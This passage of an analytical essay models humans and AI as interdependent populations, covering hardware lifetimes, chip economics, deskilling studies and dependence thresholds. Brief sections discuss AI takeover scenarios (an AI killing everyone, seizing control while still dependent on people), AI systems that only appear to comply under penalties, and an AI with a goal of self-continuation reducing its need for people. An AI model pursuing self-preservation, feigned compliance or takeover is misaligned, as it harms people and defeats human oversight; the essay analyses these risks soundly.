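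The two also differ over tacit knowledge, which workers have never written down. Lee thought that if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared and left the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might take decades to restart the factories, because thousands of people in Taiwan each know things such as which settings keep a particular machine from failing. Cotra replied that companies will train AI systems on that knowledge because it is profitable, and that more capable systems will be better at working out a new task from textbooks and trial and error.

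The first reply is strongest for chip factories, where demand exceeds supply. Even there, Lee doubted that removing workers would raise output much, since he assumed that companies had already automated most routine tasks. The reply is weaker for the thousands of less profitable products further up the supply chain. When Collier asked about those, Cotra said she expected general-purpose robots to take over making them, much as language models learned coding, conversation and essay writing at about the same time. Her forecast therefore depends on robots becoming general-purpose as well as numerous. The delays Lee cites are real, but they come from businesses with thin margins or heavy regulation, and Cotra expects neither to hold back the AI industry for more than a couple of years.

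Cotra also thinks highly capable AI might not need humanoid robots, because it could develop a completely different physical technology. Lee accepts that this could happen but thinks it might take decades. Their forecasts are hard to reconcile partly because such a technology has no production trend to extrapolate.

### Whether AI could outlast people

In 2022 the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote that losing a conflict with a powerful AI could be as deadly as everyone on Earth falling over dead within the same second. AI Impacts replied that this would probably doom the AI too, because it would have killed the people who ran the grid, made its chips and did many other jobs it relied on. Its GPUs, which AI Impacts expected to last five to seven years, would wear out with nothing to replace them.

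The essay considers the objection that a very capable AI could work out how to do all this itself. It might, but it could not be sure without practice. Even robots with hands as good as ours would not automatically have the skills, since most people could not run a chip factory. The AI could practise first, but people would notice an AI making its own chips much more easily than one lying about its aims.

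One reader commented that the essay overstates the difficulties because it never treats them as problems an AI would try to solve. Other critics have argued that the AI would not need to save the whole industrial system, because a small installation with its own power supply would not depend on the grid. Solar panels can work for about 30 years, unused chips may last for decades, and people would leave behind enormous numbers of both. On this view, the AI would have plenty of time to learn to make more, even if it took centuries.

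The lifetimes of the parts suggest that this reply is weakest on robots. With a loss rate of 9 percent a year, 1,000 chips would take about 73 years to fall to one. If 1,000 robots lasted a year each on average and nothing repaired them, they would fall to one in about seven years, or in about seven weeks if they lasted a week each. The robots would therefore run out long before the chips, unless they could repair one another. Lee accepts that an AI which needed only a thousand bodies could manage with robots that broke down every week, by constantly repairing or replacing them, but this assumes a supply of parts, and leftover parts eventually run out.

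An installation that ran for 30 years on leftover hardware would still be obligate, like fig trees without their wasps, unless it learned to build chips, panels and robots faster than its own failed. That would take abilities that no AI system has demonstrated, so the reply shows that the decline might be slow, but not whether it would ever reverse.

An AI might still kill everyone even if AI Impacts is right that doing so would be fatal to the AI. The argument assumes that the AI has long-term goals and judges its own dependence correctly, and AI Impacts accepts that an AI without such goals might not care whether it survived. Cotra argues that AI systems could plausibly take control of the world and keep it even while they still depended on people for essential physical work.

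## Deciding which side of a threshold AI would be on

The amount of AI hardware would shrink without people, so AI is an obligate mutualist. Whether people and AI could collapse together also depends on how people would fare without AI, and either side's dependence can strengthen or weaken.

### Mapping the model onto people and AI

In the two-population model, the first population is AI and the second is the industrial workforce, meaning the people able and willing to run power plants, repair servers and make chips. Using the whole human species as the second population would be wrong, because people could live by farming long after the last chip factory closed. AI's loss rate d is the rate at which hardware fails when nobody replaces it, and its benefit b is what human labour adds. Crowding stands for limits on electricity, sites and money. The workforce's r is the rate at which it would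 grow or shrink if AI disappeared.

This mapping is an inference from the earlier sections, and most of its constants have not been measured. Other researchers have modelled people and AI as interacting populations, but with different aims. Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, ask when natural selection among AI systems would favour those that help people. *A Co-Evolutionary Theory of Human-AI Coexistence* (2026) proves that stronger mutual help raises the equilibrium level of both sides. The proof covers a linear version of the paper's equations, which has only one equilibrium, so it can't show whether there is a threshold.

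### AI depends on people, but people can do without AI

If AI is the obligate partner and people can live without it, AI needs a minimum amount of human labour. The previous section's figures give a rough estimate of that minimum. The stock of computing power grows at a rate of about 1.1 a year with people and would shrink at between 0.04 and 0.6 a year without them, so human work adds between 1.14 and 1.7 a year. If that contribution fell in proportion to the workforce, the stock would stop growing when the workforce fell to between 4 and 35 percent of its present size.

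The true floor is probably higher, because part of the 1.1 comes from better chips rather than more of them, and half the staff of a power grid may not be able to run half of it.

Above the floor, the amount of AI would decline with the human population. AI hardware is replaced within years, while human numbers change over generations, so the stock of hardware would have time to adjust to each smaller workforce. The decline would be smooth, as in the earlier example of one-way dependence, because losing some AI would not stop people from supporting the rest.

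AI could also be rebuilt. People built today's AI population starting with no AI systems, which is good evidence that it needed no minimum number of them to get started. But they already had a chip industry that had grown by serving other customers, so this evidence applies only to a world with such an industry.

Lo and Zhao found that this kind of dependence can protect people. In their model, AI systems that share weights and infrastructure form a lineage. A single failure can hit a whole lineage, which people then help restore. If AI systems harm people and the human population declines, there is less help after each failure, AI becomes scarcer, and the harm fades. As long as AI lineages cannot restore themselves, they cannot drive human numbers to zero. The result assumes that the harm weakens as AI becomes rarer, so it does not apply to a sudden act that kills everyone.

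### How small the supporting industry could be

In the model, a very small workforce can sustain a very small AI population. This may not be true of real chipmaking, because some of its costs stay the same however few chips it makes. If AI shrank, each chip would cost more to make, fewer buyers could afford chips, and AI would shrink further, which would be an Allee effect in AI itself.

Factory size alone seems to produce only a weak threshold. The Memory Guy's *Why are NAND Flash Fabs So Huge?* estimates that the cost per wafer at a flash memory plant starting 250,000 silicon wafers a month is 1 percent higher than at one starting a million. The difference grows to 5 percent at 70,000 wafers and 50 percent at 8,000. Cutting output by a factor of 125 thus raises the cost per wafer by half, which a determined buyer could pay. The Chip Insider attributes the popularity of very large plants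 mostly to their being easier to manage. A plant with 100,000 wafer starts a month has about 7,000 in reserve before it becomes too full to run efficiently, and one broken machine disrupts it less than it would a smaller plant.

Advanced processors are a harder case because the plants have become so expensive. Creative Strategies' *Foundry Economics in the AI Age* estimates that the capital needed for 50,000 advanced wafers a month has risen from about $16 billion to between $28 billion and $30 billion over three generations of chips. A plant of that size running at full capacity for five years makes 3 million wafers, so the capital cost per wafer has risen from about $5,300 to about $9,700. At half capacity, the newer plant's capital cost per wafer would be over $19,000.

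An existing plant might keep running through such a slump because its owner has already paid for it, but the next plant might not be built. A fall in AI demand could therefore stop chips from improving without ending the supply of current ones. None of these figures gives an output below which advanced chipmaking becomes impossible, so they support a weak Allee effect, though a strong one remains possible.

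Estimates of the smallest population that could sustain modern industry are even rougher. The novelist Charlie Stross, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *How many people are needed to maintain current living standards?* (2010), put it between 100 million and 1 billion people. He thought civil aviation alone might need half a million specialists. Even a specialty of only 500 people would have to train about 20 new members a year, as well as their future teachers.

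In *A billion people would be plenty to sustain civilisation*, the economist John Quiggin (2025) uses trade figures to show that a billion people are more than enough. He starts with a United States of 400 million people, which imports about a fifth of what it uses. He allows 100 million people elsewhere to produce those imports and another 100 million to supply the producers. Together, these 600 million people make nearly everything a modern economy needs. This is an upper limit on the number needed, since a smaller economy might also work.

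If about half of a population works, Stross's lower figure implies some 50 million workers, close to Cotra's guess that today's AI needs tens of millions of people. Both are guesses, so their agreement is weak evidence. History doesn't help much either. Farrell (2010) notes in *The Tasmania Effect* that the theory that small populations lose technologies seems to rest more on models than on evidence. A contributor to *population after a catastrophe*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, thought it possible that even 10 percent mortality could cause everything to collapse through knock-on effects.

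Today's population of about eight billion is well above all these figures. Quiggin cites projections in which it halves every century after 2100 and reaches one billion around 2400. Gradual decline therefore won't leave too few people to sustain AI in the near term, though the sudden loss of a particular group of workers might.

### People come to depend on AI as well

Suppose AI takes over work that people used to do, and people gradually lose the ability to do it. People and AI may still do as well together as before. In the model, people's growth rate without AI falls and the most that AI can add rises by the same amount, so the best rate people can reach with AI stays at 0.4. AI keeps the loss rate of 0.1 and the maximum benefit of 0.5 used throughout.

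| People's growth rate without AI | Stable densities (AI, people) | Saddle (AI, people) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 27.7, 30.7 | none |
| −0.1 | 26.2, 26.2 | 3.8, 3.8 |
| −0.2 | 24.7, 22.7 | 7.3, 5.3 |
| −0.3 | 22.4, 18.4 | 11.6, 7.6 |
| −0.4 | none | none |

In the top row, people can recover alone and then rebuild AI, however badly both have been hit. By the third row, a shock that leaves AI at 5 and people at 4 drives both to extinction. The number of AI systems falls by only 11 percent between those rows, so someone tracking AI alone would see little change. The fold occurs when people's rate without AI reaches about −0.36. Below that rate, the pair cannot last even if undisturbed.

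From the second row down, the workforce is obligate, meaning that without AI it could not train replacements and keep essential services going, so each loss of capacity would lead to another. This is a much stronger condition than finding AI useful.

Shared failures make mutual dependence more dangerous. Lo and Zhao cite OpenAI's report that it ran about 10,000 AI agents at once on a single mathematical problem in September 2026. Having many copies offers little protection if they share weights and infrastructure, because they can all stop together, much as the drought in Borneo stopped every fig tree at once.

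### How far people already depend on AI

The best-known evidence that people lose skill when they work with AI comes from colonoscopy. Doctors look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and software can highlight them on the screen. A Polish study published in 2025 compared colonoscopies that doctors did without AI before and after they began using it routinely. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reports that the share in which they found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4 to 22.4 percent. Two of the researchers told GI & Hepatology News, in an article carried by The Hospitalist, that each doctor had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and that the drop appeared at several centres and among most of the doctors.

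Sánchez rates the result as an early signal, because a before-and-after comparison cannot rule out other changes over the same period.

A more recent trial found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors in Norway through 5,013 procedures. Each worked first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The table gives the share of procedures in which they found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

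| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

After adjustment for differences between patients, the inexperienced doctors did better with AI and returned to their earlier level without it. Neither group changed significantly from the first phase to the last, but the trial was too small to exclude a moderate loss. For the experienced doctors, the 95 percent interval extends down to a detection rate of about 23 percent, which is not much higher than the rate they would have had after a fall as large as the Polish one.

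Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, even found that doctors who had trained with AI later scored better on measures of quality, though the study was retrospective and covered only six doctors. Together, the studies show that skill can survive a period of AI use, but might not always. They cover one narrow task, and human teachers and unassisted colleagues were still available.

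Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, argue that a small loss of skill could turn into a collapse. Their model follows human capability H and the share of tasks D that people delegate to AI, both between 0 and 1:

dH/dt = α(H + ε)(1 − H)(1 − D) − βHD

The first term represents learning, which requires practice and builds on existing skill, and the second represents forgetting. The constants α and β set their speeds, and ε = 0.01 allows people with no skill left to start learning again. In a second equation, people delegate more when AI is better than they are and when others are delegating too. The model has two stable outcomes, full skill and almost none. In simulations, skill fell steeply once AI reached about 85 percent of human capability.

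The measurements behind the threshold are weak. Park and colleagues set the forgetting rate for each of four fields from a single decline, using the Polish decline for one of them. Any curve with one adjustable rate can be made to fit a single figure, so these fits don't test the model. The researchers also fitted the model to school mathematics scores from 15 countries, but they used internet adoption as a stand-in for delegation, so that fit provides little evidence about AI.

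The loss of skill is also less permanent than the paper suggests. The paper estimates that recovering from zero skill takes roughly 1/(αε), or 100/α. But if people stop delegating altogether, the equation gives about 4.6/α to regain half of full skill, because each skill relearned speeds up the next. In practice, getting people to stop delegating may be the slow part.

In some of their simulations, capability was 2.7 times higher when AI failed periodically, because the failures forced people to practise. This supports rehearsing work without AI before an emergency requires it. Safety plans often depend on people taking over if AI fails, but this is unreliable if the staff have never done it. In a chemical plant, for example, independent safety systems can shut a unit down without AI, but operators who have always relied on AI to choose the settings may struggle to run it by hand. There is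 little public evidence of full rehearsals, so how much people depend on AI in this way is largely unknown.

AI needs advanced chips, and the companies that make them increasingly need AI's orders. Kumar (2025), in *AI helped save the chip industry*, argued that customers outside AI will not pay for ever more expensive chips, and that advanced chipmaking would become unsustainable if the AI boom ended. Lapedus, in *Foundryecosystem Report*, describes a shortage of leading-edge capacity as demand for AI chips keeps growing, which counts against Kumar's suggestion that growth was already stalling. Lapedus also gives a planned cost of up to $119 billion for one project in Texas. Such investment strengthens Kumar's argument about the end of the boom, since more factories now rely on AI demand continuing.

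Dependence can also shift power without shrinking either population. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that economies, cultures and states have served people partly because they needed people's work and cooperation. As AI replaces that work, these institutions have less reason to serve people, even if no AI system tries to seize control. People may also stop investing in skills they expect AI to make worthless. If that cut the yearly intake in Stross's niche of 500 specialists from 20 to 10, the pool would eventually shrink to 250, but the decline would be hard to notice for the first few years.

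*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* disputes that this would disempower everyone. It argues that people would still own the capital and could live on its income, tax whatever AI earned, and use truthful AI advisers to warn them of trouble. Unless the AI systems are misaligned, the likely danger is that a few owners and officials gain power over everyone else. This is a strong objection to the claim that all people would lose influence together, but a weaker answer to the concern about skills, because even a rich owner can't hire engineers whom nobody has trained.

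Even so, the workforce is not obligate today. Industry ran without current AI systems only a few years ago, most of the people who ran it are still alive, and the measured losses of skill are modest and disputed. So AI currently depends on the workforce but not the reverse, except in advanced chipmaking, where each depends on the other. The workforce is also well above the minimum AI needs.

### AI becomes self-sufficient

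If machines could replace hardware as fast as it failed, AI's growth rate without people would turn positive. AI would no longer need a minimum amount of human labour, and any threshold that came from needing people would disappear. People would still depend on AI, and if they had already lost the ability to manage without it, they would be the only obligate partner.

People's survival would depend on how much AI helped them. Suppose AI can reach a density of 40 alone and people decline at a rate of 0.1 without it. At that density, AI provides 80 percent of the maximum help it can give, so people persist if that maximum is above 0.125 and die out if it is below, even though AI is plentiful. Adding more AI could save them only if the maximum were between 0.1 and 0.125.

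In nature, one partner often helps the other as a by-product of feeding or breeding, as when a fig wasp pollinates figs while laying its eggs. A self-sufficient AI population would have no such tie to people, so whether it helped them would depend on how people had designed it and on what kept that design in place.

Lo and Zhao examine how such help might erode. In their model, helping people reduces an AI lineage's growth, and natural selection favours helping only if people restore the lineages that helped them ahead of those that did not. People also have to tell the two apart accurately enough, and AI has to need the restoration. Above a certain level of self-repair, selection favours no help at all, even if people tell the lineages apart perfectly. Selection can also stop favouring help without better self-repair if AI can grow unaided, because a growing AI population spreads a limited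 supply of human help more thinly.

People may also stop judging AI systems, because judging them takes work while everyone shares the benefits, so those who leave it to others do better. Outright control doesn't solve the problem either. Lo and Zhao found that very strong penalties can favour AI systems that only appear to comply, and that good behaviour established through restrictions may fade once the restrictions end.

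The model contains no data from real AI lineages, and it treats helpfulness as a trait that selection can gradually reduce. Developers can train systems to be helpful and keep retraining them, which has no close parallel among wasps. But the model identifies a real asymmetry, because harm to people eventually harms AI only while AI needs them. Once AI is self-sufficient, something else has to limit that harm.

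A self-sufficient AI population could still collapse for other reasons. It might need a minimum number of factories and machines to make its own parts, which would be an Allee threshold unrelated to people. It could also become a partner that takes more than it gives, harming people by competing with them for land, water and electricity.

### Objections to the comparison

**Stored models resemble seeds.** Unlike a wasp species that has died out, a trained model can sit on a disk for years and run again on new hardware. This is a serious objection to calling the loss of all running AI an extinction. If people can still build chips, AI can return from storage without being retrained, just as wasps returned to Lambir from elsewhere.

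Storing models does not reduce the minimum human labour that AI needs, because a stored model can't build the hardware it runs on. Storage also helps less when people depend on AI in turn. In the example where both partners decline at a rate of 0.1 when alone, a workforce still at 26.2 needs AI hardware at a density of only about 0.6 to recover, but a workforce that has fallen to 3.8 needs hardware at a density of 3.8. Copying a model would not supply that hardware, so mutual collapse remains possible, though stored models make an early rescue easier.

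**People choose whether to build AI.** Investors, governments and voters decide how many chips to buy, so AI's growth rate can change suddenly without anyone dying or losing a skill. The model's curves cannot capture this. In a related criticism, Jedlička (2026) argues in *Why do we need social singularity?* that gradual scenarios of AI risk, including the one by Kulveit and colleagues, contain feedback that worsens a decline but leave out protest, conflict and political change, which could slow or reverse it.

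His point counts against any forecast that extends today's trends along a smooth curve to a fold. People who see their skills disappearing can start practising again, and a government can pay for a chip plant that no company wants. But people's choices can also cause a collapse. Jedlička recalls that a sound bank can fail because its customers expect it to fail and withdraw their money. If enough investors expected AI to fail, they could cut off its supply of chips while every engineer was still at work.

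The floor still applies despite this objection, because AI needs the labour whatever people decide. Meeting it is necessary but not sufficient, which is why the mapping counts only people willing to do the work. The objection does invalidate the dates and speeds that the equations produce.

**Labour is specialised.** Eight billion people could not keep AI running if none of them knew how to maintain a chip factory. Suppose AI hardware relies on 1,000 skills, and each has an independent one in 1,000 chance of losing its last practitioners in a given year. The chance of losing at least one skill that year is about 63 percent, even if the total workforce barely changes.

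This objection rules out any threshold stated as a headcount, including the range of 4 to 35 percent given above and Stross's 100 million. AI would need a minimum number of people with each essential skill, and a shortage in any one skill would put it below the threshold. Location also matters. The OECD finds that most investment in new chip capacity is going to the economies that already produce the most chips, so a disaster in one of them could do damage far out of proportion to its share of the population.

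Specialisation might also make AI's decline less smooth than the one-way model predicts, since losing one small group could halt a whole chain. But AI might help replace lost specialists by teaching newcomers, if the specialists' knowledge had been recorded in time.

**A system that foresaw the threshold could avoid it.** People can foresee a shortage of something they depend on and change their plans, and AI systems may be able to, but fig wasps can't. A capable AI system with the goal of continuing to exist would have a reason to keep enough people running its infrastructure, and a government that knew its staff could no longer run the grid by hand could retrain them.

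Foresight makes a crossing less likely only if someone knows roughly where the threshold is and people act on that knowledge. Even yeast researchers with dozens of identical cultures had trouble locating a fold. Companies that see the danger might still leave it to others to keep staff trained to work without AI, because a company that does this pays the full cost while its rivals share the benefit of a more resilient economy. Lo and Zhao found the same problem in judging AI systems.

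An AI system that understood its dependence on people might try to protect them, or it might try to remove the threshold by needing them less. Such foresight therefore weakens the prediction that AI would collapse along with people, but it would not necessarily make people safer.

### What to measure

Which kind of threshold applies depends on each side's growth rate without the other. A side counts as able to live alone only if it can maintain itself for years without drawing on stocks.

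| AI without people | Workforce without AI | What it would mean |
|---|---|---|
| shrinks | maintains itself | AI has a floor in human labour, and people can rebuild it |
| shrinks | shrinks | both can collapse together |
| maintains itself | shrinks | people depend on AI, and AI does not depend on them |
| maintains itself | maintains itself | neither needs the other, so their dependence creates no threshold |

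An operator could measure AI's loss rate on a small scale by supplying a data centre with power, keeping all technicians out for a year, and counting the machines still working at the end. If 90 percent survived, the loss rate would be about 0.1 a year. That would replace the previous section's wide range with a direct measurement, though only for hardware of that age in that building. The next step is to measure what share of the failed hardware automated systems can replace with no human work anywhere in production or installation. AI is still obligate as long as that share is below 100 percent.

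Cotra and Lee mostly agree on what would show that figure rising. Both would watch how many humanoid robots factories make and how good the robots' hands become. Lee would pay particular attention to cost and ease of repair. Cotra would also track how many people the AI population needs. If that number fell, AI's floor would be dropping, even while AI was still obligate.

Estimating the workforce's rate requires rehearsals with AI switched off. A hospital or power company could run for three days without it, record how long staff took to regain safe control, and repeat the exercise each year. Stable recovery times would suggest that people could still manage alone, while steadily longer ones would suggest that dependence was becoming mutual. A short rehearsal can make people look more self-sufficient than they are, because an organisation can run for a while on spare parts and finished plans,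 as Shou's yeast survived on stored nutrients. Longer trials in a few places would therefore be more informative than short ones everywhere.

A useful measure for each essential skill is the ratio of newly qualified people to people leaving. If it stays below one, the workforce is approaching the minimum it needs in that skill, even if total employment is rising. In chipmaking, companies could estimate how many advanced chips they would sell if AI orders stopped. If those sales would pay for the next plant, the industry could outlast a slump in AI. Otherwise, a slump could damage the supply of chips that any later recovery would need.

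If both growth rates turned out to be negative, the next step would be to estimate how far the pair was from the separatrix. Recovery after real outages would give some indication. If similar outages took longer to repair each year, and each left fewer trained people or working machines than the one before, the pair would be moving closer to the separatrix. Restoring the hardware alone might then not be enough, because the workforce could by that point be the scarcer partner.
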